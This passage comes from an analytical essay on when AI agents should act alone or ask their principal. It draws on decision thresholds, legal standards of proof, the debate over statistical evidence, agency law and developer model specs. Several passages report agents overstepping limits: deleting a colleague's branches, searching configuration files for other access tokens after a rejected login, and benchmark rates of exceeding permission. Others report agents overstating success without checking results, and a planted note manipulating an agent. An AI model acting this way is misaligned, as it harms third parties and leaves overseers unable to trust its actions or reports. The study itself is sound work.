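A developer can mark down estimates that are consistently too high, and a statistical correction of this kind nearly closed the gap between GPT's average confidence and its accuracy. But the estimates also did little to separate good work from bad. When models gave estimates after finishing the work, a randomly chosen solved task received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one only 51 to 58% of the time, depending on the model, while chance would give 50%. Corrected estimates from such a model would cluster around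 its overall success rate, and hardly any would come near 99.5%.

Claude's doubts were not much more informative than its confidence. In 97% of tasks, Claude grew less confident as it worked, and three quarters of the way through, it put its chance of success at 17% on average, which was below its real success rate. Its confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it went on to solve, so an agent that asked for help whenever it began to have doubts would often have asked about tasks it was going to solve anyway.

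Instructing the estimating agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. The share of failed tasks that it gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, the agent doing an ordinary check gave a short fix an 85% chance because it looked plausible. When instructed to look for bugs, it found that a later step in the program would discard the new data, and it gave the fix, which did fail, a 25% chance. However, the instruction lowered GPT's estimates for good and bad work alike. Claude and Gemini seemed to get better at telling the two apart, but that could be random variation. An agent about to delete branches should probably still look for reasons not to, since the search takes little effort and may turn up a fact that settles the question.

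*ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on machine-learning research, describes an agent that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the method it was trying to beat had scored 3,395. The agent made such statements after changing code or starting a job, without first checking the results. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures that users reported, counts 237 reports of agents that expressed more certainty than they should have. These reports show that the problem occurs outside laboratories, but not how common it is.

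Signals inside the model may give a better estimate of p than asking the agent. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) measured such signals while models worked on three sets of interactive tasks. The signals predicted success better than methods that relied on the models' output. However, the models were small, and a company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot measure its internal signals.

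These measurements all concern whether an agent will succeed at a task, while the question in the branch deletion was whether the agent had permission and had picked the right branches. Agents may be better or worse at judging that. Newer models have also replaced the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested, and a model that solves more tasks would be less overconfident even if its estimates stayed the same. Still, the threshold for acting alone is very high. In the coding tests, Gemini succeeded about 20% of the time when its estimate was close to 100%. If an agent's near-certainty about branches were that unreliable, each deletion would lose about 160 units on average.

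A record of past results is better evidence than the agent's own estimate, but it takes a long time to build. A developer would need to see about 1,200 deletions in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 400, which is what 0.9975 requires. Those deletions would also have to be similar to the ones the agent will face later.

### Pricing the harm, and who bears it

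The formula requires only the ratio of harm to benefit, not a price in money for either, and for many decisions a rough ratio is enough. This matters because nobody can say exactly what a year of William Baude's lecture notes was worth, or how much it harms someone when an agent reads a private finance file. If the harm in the branch example were 20 instead of 200, the agent should still ask at any probability between 0.5 and 0.975. If it were 2,000, the upper limit would be 0.99975, so an agent that is 90% sure should ask in all three cases.

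Rough guesses go wrong mainly when they leave out the rare disaster. Suppose a mistaken deletion does 20 units of harm nine times out of ten, because the colleague has most of the work elsewhere, and 2,000 units one time in ten. The average harm is 218 units. Someone who planned for the typical case would set H at 20, less than a tenth of what it should be.

Courts compare harms without putting numbers on them. In *Addington*, the Court needed only to find that a person wrongly committed loses much more than the state does when it wrongly lets someone go. This approach leaves the law with only a few standards, but judges may not be able to apply more than that consistently. McCauliff concluded that adding more would confuse them.

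A more serious difficulty is that the formula adds up gains and losses as if they belonged to the same person. In the branch example, the user gets the tidy list but a colleague loses the work. If the agent counted only the user's loss, perhaps 5 for an awkward conversation, the threshold for deleting when it can't ask would fall from 0.995 to 0.83. An agent that serves its principal faithfully could easily make this mistake. The harm has to include losses to everyone affected. The principal can reasonably accept a lower threshold when all the losses would be his, as with his own files, but he can't accept one on behalf of his colleagues.

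Even with every loss included, the formula can give the wrong answer. If the user would gain 1,000 from the deletion and the colleague would lose 200, the threshold drops to one in six. The agent could then delete the branches when it was probably not allowed to, because the user wanted it badly enough. Lord Camden rejected a similar argument in Entick's case, when the government pleaded that it needed the power to seize papers. The size of the benefit may affect how careful an agent must be about facts such as whether a backup exists. Except in an emergency, it should not make up for weak grounds for believing that the agent has permission.

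### Small risks over many actions

An agent that acts alone only when it is at least 99.75% sure will still make mistakes, even if its estimates are accurate. If it made a thousand deletions at exactly that level of confidence, two or three would be wrong on average, and the chance of at least one mistake would be about 92%. Anthropic studied a sample of nearly a million tool calls, of which about 8,000 appeared irreversible. At the same error rate of one in 400, about 20 of those would be mistakes.

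The formula partly allows for this because it works with averages. If a thousand deletions gain more than two or three mistakes destroy, the total is positive. But a positive total does little for the colleague whose work is gone, particularly if the gains went to other people. Averaging also makes sense only if no single loss is too large to recover from. A company that loses its only customer database may fail before later gains can make up for the loss.

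Thousands of copies of one model can also misread the same kind of instruction in the same way, so a fault that would be a rare accident in one employee becomes widespread. Adding a second model gives less protection than it seems to, because different models can make the same mistake. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models before the work began whether each task would succeed, all three gave the same yes-or-no answer for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those unanimous answers were correct.

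Whether an agent should act alone can also depend on how it counts its actions. Suppose it has two hundred branches to delete and is 99.9% sure of each. Each deletion clears the 0.9975 threshold, so an agent that judged them separately would delete all two hundred without asking. But there is an 18% chance that at least one deletion is wrong, and the expected harm of the whole job is 40 units. Showing the user a single list might impose a burden of 5 units, since two hundred names take longer to read than one, which is still much less than the expected harm. An agent should therefore apply the threshold to the whole job, because otherwise it could avoid review by splitting a large deletion into small ones.

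### Fixed rules or a calculation each time

Agents estimate p poorly, so there is a good case for fixed rules, such as "never delete anything on the shared server without asking". Without such a rule, an agent in the middle of a job only has to raise its estimate from 99% to 99.8% to go from asking to acting, and no user could tell from outside whether the change was warranted. An attacker could cause that change by planting a note that the team has cleared the branches for deletion. It is harder to argue an agent out of following a rule. The user also knows in advance what the agent will do, and anyone can check afterwards whether it complied.

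The usual objection to rules is that they handle unusual cases badly, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Gates* provides good examples. Before that decision, courts applied a two-part test to tips from informants. The affidavit had to show both that the informant was reliable and how he knew what he claimed, and strength on one point could not make up for weakness on the other. In a Texas case, a robbery suspect had confessed, handed over $800 of the stolen cash and told police that the gun was in his accomplice's apartment. The court threw out the warrant because the affidavit did not properly explain how he knew about the gun. In *Gates*, police had received an anonymous letter accusing a couple of dealing drugs and had confirmed some of its details. The Illinois courts found that this failed the test. The Supreme Court replaced the test with a judgment based on all the circumstances,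 and warned that police who faced excessive scrutiny might stop applying for warrants and search without them. Users may similarly turn off an agent's questions if it asks about everything.

A rule that ignores how much harm a mistake would do can also waste the reviewer's time. "Always ask before deleting" would require the agent to ask even about temporary files it made a minute earlier. If wrongly deleting a file would do less harm than interrupting the reviewer, asking is never better than going ahead.

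These are objections to badly drawn rules, though, and the law suggests a way to draw better ones. Courts do not work out a new threshold for each defendant. Every juvenile accused of a crime gets the standard from *Winship*, whether the amount stolen is $112 or $100,000, because the Court weighed the possible harms once for that whole class of case. The particular facts matter when someone decides whether the evidence meets the standard. The people who deploy agents can likewise weigh the harms in advance and decide which kinds of action an agent may take alone, which it must ask about first and which are off limits. They can revise the list as they learn more about the agent's mistakes.

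The calculation supports this division of labour. In the branch example, asking is best at any probability from 0.5 to 0.9975, so an agent that can't tell 70% from 95% will still choose correctly if it follows a rule to ask. Precision matters near the two ends of that range. At the upper end, where overconfidence does the most damage, the decision should not rest on the agent's own estimate. The rule can instead require facts that someone else could check, as *Terry* did. For the branch, these could be that the user named it, that its history shows nobody else's work, and that a backup exists.

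## Statistical grounds and grounds about the case at hand

A branch's history is evidence about that branch, but much of what an agent knows is about whole classes of cases. Suppose a bank's agent learns that 98% of accounts with a certain profile are fraudulent. A customer's account fits the profile, and the agent has no other evidence against her. May it close the account? Lawyers and philosophers have argued about versions of this question since the 1970s.

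### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

A thousand people watch an event at a stadium, but only ten bought tickets. The organisers sue one spectator, John, for gatecrashing. Nobody saw how he got in, and he has no receipt. On this evidence, the probability that he gatecrashed is 99%, far above the 50% that a civil suit requires and above the 90% or so that judges on average associate with a criminal conviction. Yet Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, report that practitioners and scholars overwhelmingly distrust such evidence. They would accept a video of John climbing the fence, even if videos were no more reliable than the statistical evidence. Blome-Tillmann, in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox*, points out that if the organisers won, they could bring the same case against every spectator,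 including the ten who paid.

The blue bus case is based on a real accident, which the philosopher Martin Smith recounts in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* In 1941 a bus forced a driver, Betty Smith, into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She could not say whose bus it was, but only one company, Rapid Transit, ran a line on that street. She sued the company and lost. The state's highest court said the "mathematical chances" perhaps favoured her somewhat, but that this was not enough. In the philosophers' version, the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses in the area. A court would not hold the company liable on that basis, but it would accept the testimony of an eyewitness who said the bus was blue, even if such witnesses are right only 70% of the time.

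The bank's agent is in much the same position as the stadium's organisers. If 10,000 accounts fit the profile, 200 belong to honest customers, and the evidence against them is exactly as strong as the evidence against the fraudsters. Closing an account is less serious than a conviction, though it can leave someone without access to their wages. The formula that compares the harms of error implies that the agent should close the account unless a wrongful closure does more than 49 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If that seems too quick, the statistical evidence must lack something that the formula does not take into account.

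### What the odds might lack

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence is inadequate when it lacks a causal link to the fact in question. In her example, a taxi causes an accident at night, and Red Cab operates six out of ten cabs in town. If a witness said the cab looked red, its being red would explain what the witness saw. A drunken party that Red Cab had given for its drivers that evening would also count as evidence, because it could explain the accident. The company's share of the cabs neither helped to cause the accident nor resulted from it. Thomson argues that a jury relying on that share would be right only by luck, and that imposing liability on such a basis is unjust. Jurors therefore need to be sure enough that some fact before them guarantees the defendant's liability through a causal link. She accepts statistics that help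 to establish such a link. For example, hiring statistics can reveal an employer's intention to discriminate, which would explain why it turned down a particular applicant.

Smith objects that a court may properly rely on a witness whose lie no one has detected. The blue bus then played no part in causing the testimony, but the verdict is still acceptable on the evidence the court had. Thomson can partly answer this, because she requires only that jurors be sufficiently confident of a causal link, and they can be confident but wrong. She has more difficulty explaining why luck should matter so much when the risk of a mistake is the same, since a company that pays for someone else's accident is just as badly off whether the jury relied on false testimony or on a percentage.

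Enoch and colleagues ask instead what the court would have believed if the truth had been different. They call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone with a ticket in a million-ticket lottery does not know from the odds alone that her ticket has lost. She does know once she reads the winning numbers in a newspaper, even if misprints make the chance of error just as large. Had her ticket won, the newspaper would probably have shown it, whereas the odds would have been the same. Similarly, if the bus had belonged to another company, the eyewitness would probably have given different testimony, but the Blue Bus Company would still have owned 70% of the buses.

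Enoch, Spectre and Fisher object to convicting people on statistics alone because of the incentives this creates. If 98% of spectators are gatecrashers and courts convict on that figure, a spectator will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. To deter him, courts need evidence that would have been different if he had behaved differently. They do not conclude that courts should require knowledge for its own sake. For their own children, they would prefer a legal system that convicts fewer innocent people to one whose convictions meet a higher philosophical standard.

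In Smith's counterexample, a hundred people carry televisions out of a looted shop. Only one of the televisions was paid for, and the police catch Joe with one. Suppose he stole it on impulse. If he hadn't, he would have gone home without a television and there would be no evidence against him. The evidence is then sensitive to his guilt, but convicting him on it still seems wrong. A court also can't tell whether the evidence is sensitive until it has decided whether Joe is guilty, so sensitivity is a poor test for a court or an agent to apply case by case. This problem is less serious for the argument from incentives, which concerns the effects of a general policy. How that argument applies to the bank depends on what the profile contains. A customer may be able to protect herself by behaving honestly if the profile is built from what she does with the account, but not if it is built from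 her age and postcode.

Smith proposes that the evidence should provide what he calls normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. If the eyewitness was wrong about the blue bus, there must be an explanation, such as a lie, a hallucination or a copied logo. If the court reaches the wrong conclusion from the market share, no such explanation is needed, because some buses always belonged to other companies. Smith suggests adding this test to the usual standards of proof rather than replacing them, since testimony can pass it and still be too unreliable to convict anyone.

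Police sometimes find a suspect only by running a DNA sample from a crime scene through a database. Smith's test would rule out a conviction on the match alone, because a coincidental match, though very unlikely, would not need a special explanation. Di Bello replies in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if DNA evidence fails for this reason, so does virtually all other trial evidence.

Blome-Tillmann's objection is more troubling for the bank. He imagines that the organisers of a bullfight sue Luis, a 22-year-old student of political science, for gatecrashing. Only 300 of the 1,000 spectators paid, and activists left flyers claiming responsibility for the rest. Surveys show that 86% of people his age disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83% of people who have studied social sciences or the humanities. If Luis paid, there should be some explanation of why he went, perhaps that his sister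 was one of the bullfighters. His innocence therefore calls for more explanation than his guilt, so the evidence passes Smith's test, yet it would still be wrong to find against him. The bank's agent also picks out its customer by a profile rather than at random. If a student's account receives forty payments a day, there should be some explanation, but the agent needs to ask for it before treating the lack of one as proof.

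Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, propose that in any decision a person should treat something as a reason for acting only if they know it. Their evidence comes from how people criticise each other. Suppose a man holds a one-dollar ticket in a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 first prize. He reasons that he will lose, so he sells the ticket for a cent. His premise is almost certainly true, but his reasoning is absurd, and they think the best explanation is that he didn't know he would lose. Similarly, a prison guard under orders to shoot only escaping prisoners is at fault if he shoots on a hunch, even if the prisoner was escaping. By this rule, the bank's agent may not reason "she is a fraudster, so I should close her account", because it doesn't know that she is one.

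The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that people constantly have to act without knowing which option is best. They can only choose one with a good chance of success and a fairly small downside, and nobody blames them if it turns out badly. Hawthorne and Stanley can accept much of this because their rule restricts what a person may use as a reason, and only indirectly what the person does. A surgeon may perform a risky operation because the risk is worth taking, but not on the ground that the patient will survive. Similarly, the bank's agent knows the 98% figure and could give that as its reason. The rule then no longer forbids closing the account, but it is still useful because whatever an agent writes goes back into its prompt. If the agent records "probably fraudulent" as "fraudulent", it will treat a guess as a fact in every later step.

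### Individual suspicion and "Plausible Cause"

Police similarly need grounds to suspect the particular person or thing they want to search. Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, imagines a computer model, known to be 80% accurate, that predicts that a certain car is carrying drugs. That is well above the 45 to 50% that surveyed judges gave for probable cause. But Berman writes that courts have consistently found such statistical likelihoods too general to meet even the most permissive legal standard. She thinks the issue needs another look because AI predictions will be more accurate than people's, and so more tempting to use. The requirement is also less strict than it sounds, since the Supreme Court let police arrest all three people in the car with the cocaine, though in that case the police had at least found something in that particular car.

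*Plausible Cause* (Brennan-Marquez, 2017) argues that probable cause requires the police to explain why the facts they observed suggest a crime, and that it was never about numbers. A judge must be able to examine that explanation. A machine that produces only a prediction gives the judge no explanation to examine, and even a very accurate prediction cannot replace one. The paper adds that judging depends more on prudence than on intelligence, so the problem would remain even if machines became much more intelligent.

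A response, *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), accepts that probable cause involves explanation as well as probability. It objects that the case against machines depends on an imaginary device that hides flaws in the argument. The objection is stronger now that agents can cite the records they relied on. If the bank's agent cites particular payments and a complaint from someone who lost money, a reviewer can look them up, which isn't possible with a bare score of 98%.

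An explanation also lets a reviewer notice relevant facts the odds don't reflect. Suppose the profile picks out accounts that receive many small payments and send the total abroad each month. A reviewer who knows this can ask whether the customer collects money for relatives or a charity. If the reviewer sees only the score, they can do little except accept or reject it.

### The price of refusing the odds

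The standard reply to all these theories is that all evidence is ultimately statistical. A witness's word counts as evidence only because witnesses like her are usually right, and if she is right 70% of the time, about thirty of every hundred buses she identifies as blue will belong to someone else. Thomson answers that statistics can show how far to trust a causal link without themselves being a causal link. Records of a witness's past mistakes, for example, help a court judge whether the colour of the bus explains her testimony. This answer preserves the distinction between the two kinds of evidence, but it does not show that observing the distinction justifies making more mistakes.

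Refusing to act on accurate predictions can cause serious harm. If victims lose another $500 to each of the 9,800 fraudulent accounts while the bank waits for better evidence, they lose $4.9 million in total, and they are as innocent as the 200 honest customers. In medicine, such a refusal could lead to deaths, and few people object when a doctor relies on statistics to make a diagnosis. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) makes the related point that reasons for belief unrelated to accuracy do not straightforwardly support the conclusion that statistics are insufficient for legal responsibility. A complete ban on statistical grounds would therefore be hard to defend.

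However, the bank's agent usually has options besides closing an account or ignoring it. Let a correct closure be worth 1 and a wrongful one −20. Closing every account that fits the profile then gains 0.98 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.58 per account on average. Suppose the agent instead holds outgoing payments for a day and asks the customer to explain them, and this delay is worth −0.1. If the check reliably separates fraudsters from honest customers, the average gain is 0.98 − 0.1 = 0.88. The odds are a good reason to check these accounts before others, and the check can produce evidence about the individual customer. The odds alone may have to justify stronger action when the agent cannot learn more and waiting would do more harm than a mistake.

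### Warnings about the agent's own reasoning

Statistics can also give an agent reason to doubt its own conclusions. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) describes an agent that examines a software library and correctly infers that attackers could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator can't point to an error, and its warning is mistaken in this case. The agent accepts that its evidence probably doesn't justify its conclusion but still believes it, a state philosophers call epistemic akrasia. Like the odds at the stadium, the warning concerns a class of cases rather than the particular one.

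The veto, as Agolli calls it, is the intuitive rule that an agent should give up any conclusion it judges unjustified. Agolli agrees that this is the best policy for an agent that can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones, but some agents might be able to tell them apart without being aware of it. Agolli imagines 1,000 conclusions that have drawn a warning, of which 900 rest on defective reasoning and 100 on sound reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion gains a point and keeping a defective one loses a point. An internal signal, present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the defective ones, influences which conclusions the agent keeps, but the agent can't consult it when assessing its own reasoning.

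| What the agent does | Sound conclusions kept | Defective conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keeps those with the signal | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| Keeps those with the signal, subject to the veto | 38 | 1 | +37 |

In the last row, the agent's self-assessment has some information of its own, such as the result of an imperfect test. It is correct in 920 of the 1,000 cases, yet applying the veto lowers the score. The veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent would otherwise keep a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, and the reasoning was sound in 57 of those. A self-assessment can therefore be reliable overall but wrong in most of the cases where it overrules the agent.

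The same conflict can arise when the self-assessment is right. In another of Agolli's examples, an auditing agent sees that two entries share an identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. That agent should drop its conclusion. Since the conflict looks the same in both cases, someone has to examine the reasoning to find out which side is wrong.

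Agolli concludes that an agent should scrutinize a belief after a warning but not automatically withdraw it. The agent may need to check its work, qualify its report or postpone an irreversible action. A self-assessment should be able to force a withdrawal only if there is evidence that this improves the agent's ability to tell sound from defective reasoning in the disputed cases. The example shows only that such an agent is possible. So far, researchers have measured internal signals of whether a model's answers are correct, not of whether its reasoning was sound.

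Even in this favourable example, only 68% of the conclusions that the agent keeps because of its signal are sound, and only 56% of the disputed ones. These rates may be high enough to justify further investigation, but they are far too low to justify an action that is hard to undo. The bank's agent could still suspect the customer after such a warning, but it should not close her account until someone has reviewed the evidence.

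## What a principal's request authorises

An agent usually gets its authority by agreement, through a request from its principal, whereas a search warrant lets an officer enter a house without the owner's agreement. What the agent may do therefore depends heavily on what the request covers.

The comparison with warrants is weakest where only the principal's own things are at stake. Police don't need a warrant if the owner freely lets them in, and a user who tells an agent to delete his old drafts likewise authorises the deletion, even if he has a bad reason or none. The agent has to show only that these are the files he meant and that he understands they will be gone, not that the drafts are worthless.

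The comparison still applies to other people's property, data and money, because the principal can't consent on their behalf. An agent needs either the owners' permission to act on these things or a rule that gives its principal authority over them. Such rules are common. For example, a company may let a team leader delete abandoned branches. To rely on a rule like this, the agent needs grounds to believe that the rule exists and gives its principal that authority.

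Some tasks involve both the user's own interests and someone else's. A user is free to delete his copy of a colleague's email, but an agent that forwards the email to a client exposes what the colleague wrote in confidence.

### Actual, implied and apparent authority

Agency law governs people who act for others, as employees, brokers and lawyers do. Its central concept is actual authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands, when acting, that the principal wants done. Some of this authority is express, which means the principal put it into words. The rest is implied, because no principal can spell out every step.

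*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) illustrates implied authority with the example of an office assistant. At 3 p.m. the boss hands over an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it overnight by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The legal test is whether the assistant reasonably believed the boss wanted this. The choice is easy to defend if FedEx seemed the most reliable, since the boss stressed urgency and did not mention cost. Chartering a plane would be much harder to defend, even though it would also meet the deadline.

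*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the American Law Institute's restatement, which extends implied authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. An overeager agent could easily abuse this phrase. In an incident from Anthropic's log, a system rejected an agent's login partway through a task, and the agent began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which work like passwords. A working token may well have been necessary to finish the job. But someone could have issued those tokens for a different task, and the user had given no sign of wanting the agent to use them. An act's usefulness for the goal is only evidence that the principal wants it, and here the failed login was evidence that the agent had reached the limit of its permission.

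Apparent authority depends on what outsiders reasonably believe because of something the principal said or did. Suppose a company introduces an employee to its suppliers as its buyer but privately forbids her to spend more than $1,000. If she orders goods for $5,000, a supplier who did not know about the limit can hold the company to the order. Apparent authority protects the supplier but does not give the buyer permission. She has still exceeded her actual authority and may be liable to the company.

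An AI agent with a company email address and a stored payment card can look fully authorised to everyone it deals with. It should not take their willingness to deal with it as a sign that its principal agreed. The principal may have to pay even if it never agreed. Desai and Riedl recount how an Air Canada chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount in 2022. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for information from one of its agents. The tribunal treated the case as careless misinformation, not apparent authority, but it protected the customer for much the same reason.

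These legal categories fit AI agents imperfectly, since the law developed them for people who can lose their jobs or pay damages. Desai and Riedl therefore use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to software for ways to do both. They emphasise application programming interfaces, the defined channels through which one program asks another for a service, because these can limit what an agent can do. However, an interface may accept a command to delete a branch the user didn't mean, so the agent still has to interpret the request.

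### Interpreting a request as the principal would

Under the restatement, an agent must infer "in a reasonable manner" what the principal wants. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The user has not specified the platform, the kinds of transaction, the customers or the marketing methods, so the agent has to use discretion over all of these. Kolt adds that a principal may leave gaps deliberately, perhaps because the agent has better training or because nobody can foresee every contingency. A gap is therefore not always an oversight that the agent should report.

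The duty to interpret can narrow an instruction as well as widen it, and it sometimes leads an agent to depart from the principal's literal words. In some circumstances the agent must ask the principal, though Kolt also notes that every question takes the principal's time and reduces the value of delegating.

Human agents are also guided by a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to exploit an ambiguity for their own benefit or a third party's without the principal's consent. That duty would do little to stop the agent that deleted the branches, because it was trying to please its user. Kolt accepts that self-interest, the main cause of trouble with human agents, is so far a smaller factor with AI agents, though evidence of it is growing. He also discusses a proposal that suits the branch deletion better, which is to train "humble" agents that remain uncertain about what their principals want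 and so ask more often.

### Three short requests

"Clean up old branches" plainly covers listing branches and checking their dates and owners. It probably also covers deleting some, since there are few other ways to clean up a branch, but the verb alone doesn't settle this. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files, when the user presumably wanted them sorted. The branch request also leaves open which branches count as old and whether the user meant to include those on the shared server. A careful human assistant might delete the user's own local branches whose work was already part of the main program, and ask about everything else. Anthropic is stricter and instructs its approval classifier, an AI model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user,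 that even "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

A user who tells an agent to "cancel my job" has consented to the end of one job without specifying which, and the word "my" limits that consent to the user's own jobs. If the cluster's records show that the user has one job running, the agent can cancel it. If there are two, the agent has permission to cancel one of them but doesn't know which, so it should ask. The request doesn't cover a colleague's job, however closely its name matches. The user may also have forgotten that cancelling will destroy a week of results. The request arguably covers that loss, but an assistant who noticed it would mention it before cancelling.

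Anthropic's classifier is supposed to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. People often phrase instructions as questions, so the literal reading may be wrong. Either way, the user wants to know what is broken and how to repair it, so the agent can read the error messages, reproduce the fault in a test copy and draft a change. The user can discard an unwanted draft. But if the agent misreads the user and installs the repair on a live system, it could interrupt a service that other people rely on.

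In all three cases, a weak sign of consent is enough for steps that are easy to reverse and affect only the user. A consequential action needs words or circumstances that show the user meant that action on that target.

### How often agents go beyond the request

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, published in October 2026, tests how well agents observe such limits. They started with 44 real cases of agents overstepping, taken from news reports, online forums, research papers and policy documents. For each case they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and the specific actions that would exceed the permission. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent to reach 286 tasks.

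In one task, the user asks for the cause of a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right answer, but it also posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

The tests ran in a simulated environment, where the agent could question a simulated user who answered but never volunteered what the limits were. The four models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Each ran at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 24 configurations in total.

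Agents overstepped in 19.2% of all runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. Ability did not explain the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of the tasks, and across the 24 configurations, how often agents finished did not correlate with how often they overstepped. The harness sometimes mattered. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the harnesses and in 19% in the third.

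Higher stakes made agents only slightly more careful, if at all. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would directly cause harm, such as a privacy breach or a financial loss. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. Only Gemini was clearly more restrained when harm was likely. An agent that refuses harmful requests may therefore still go beyond what a harmless request authorises.

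Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The association remained after adjustment for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. Claude consulted the user in 45.6% of runs and Gemini in 8.3%. Asking probably helps, but the experiment can't show by how much, because agents may ask more often on tasks where the limit is easier to notice. The simulated user also knew exactly what was forbidden and was scripted to refuse it, whereas real users are sometimes busy, unsure what they want or easily persuaded by how an agent phrases the question.

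Zhang and colleagues looked only for oversteps they had listed in advance, so the agents may have committed others. Deciding what counts as an overstep also takes judgment. A human checker agreed with the AI judge on 97 of 100 runs. In one of the other three, the user asked the agent to send a performer's show dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers with a short memo. The human thought this went beyond the request, but the AI judge counted it as useful context. A booking agent can do little with a date without knowing the city, so the request seems to cover the cities, but the ticket tiers are harder to justify.

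### When a sign of consent doesn't cover the action

In March 2026 Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its approval classifier had let through, which made up about nine of the 52 in one test. In most of the cases it examined, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but had treated something the user said or did as consent to an action it did not cover.

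One user had told an agent to "clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of proposed changes to a shared program, and cleaning one up might mean fixing typos or removing leftover code. The agent planned to force-push, which overwrites the history of the work on the server. The user's request concerned the right pull request but did not mention replacing its history. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier took this as approval for the new one.

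Nine misses are too few to support firm percentages, but the pattern fits the branch deletion, where the user had also given a real instruction. The pattern suggests that training models to recognise danger will not solve the problem by itself. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but none of the versions produced a net improvement.

Consent can also be wrongly inferred when one agent hands work to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so whatever the first agent asks for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at the moment of handover, while it can still compare the instruction with what the user requested. Agency law has a similar safeguard. Kolt explains that a human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, except in emergencies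 when they can't reach the principal.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it did so because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The revised Spec puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

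*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows only the literal words of a request is least useful in the cases its user did not foresee, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. If a user asks it to send an angry email, the model may point out that he might regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of his regret as a decision he has already made. Likewise, even if an agent is right that the user would agree to the branch deletion if asked, he has not yet given permission.

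The revision also covers what models should do with background knowledge. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. She has mentioned in another conversation that she is pregnant, and ChatGPT should keep this out of the message. Hardly anyone would disagree, which illustrates Mowshowitz's complaint that many of the new examples are too easy to teach a model much about difficult cases. The agent would face a harder decision if the new restaurant's booking form asked about dietary needs.

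OpenAI wants memories and earlier conversations to inform a model's understanding of what people want, but these are better evidence of preferences than of permission. One pressure in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is an earlier instruction that has expired but still seems to apply. An agent can safely remember that a user likes short branch lists, but last month's permission to delete branches is poor evidence that the user wants more deleted today.

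Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI downgraded the rule that models should control and communicate the side effects of their actions. It was a root-level rule, which only OpenAI could alter, and is now a default that users can explicitly override. He reports Claude Opus's assessment that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The change makes sense when the side effects are limited to the user's own files, because the user can consent to losing them. It is harder to defend when they affect other people, in which case the agent has to rely on OpenAI's separate rules about minimising harm.

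Anthropic's instructions to its classifier define authorisation much more narrowly than OpenAI's instructions to its models. Anthropic tells the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. But the two sets of instructions are for different roles. A model that has to complete a task can't wait for an explicit instruction at every step, whereas a classifier only decides whether to allow a risky action. If it wrongly blocks one, the agent can usually find another way to do the job.

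### Reading narrowly, and what it costs

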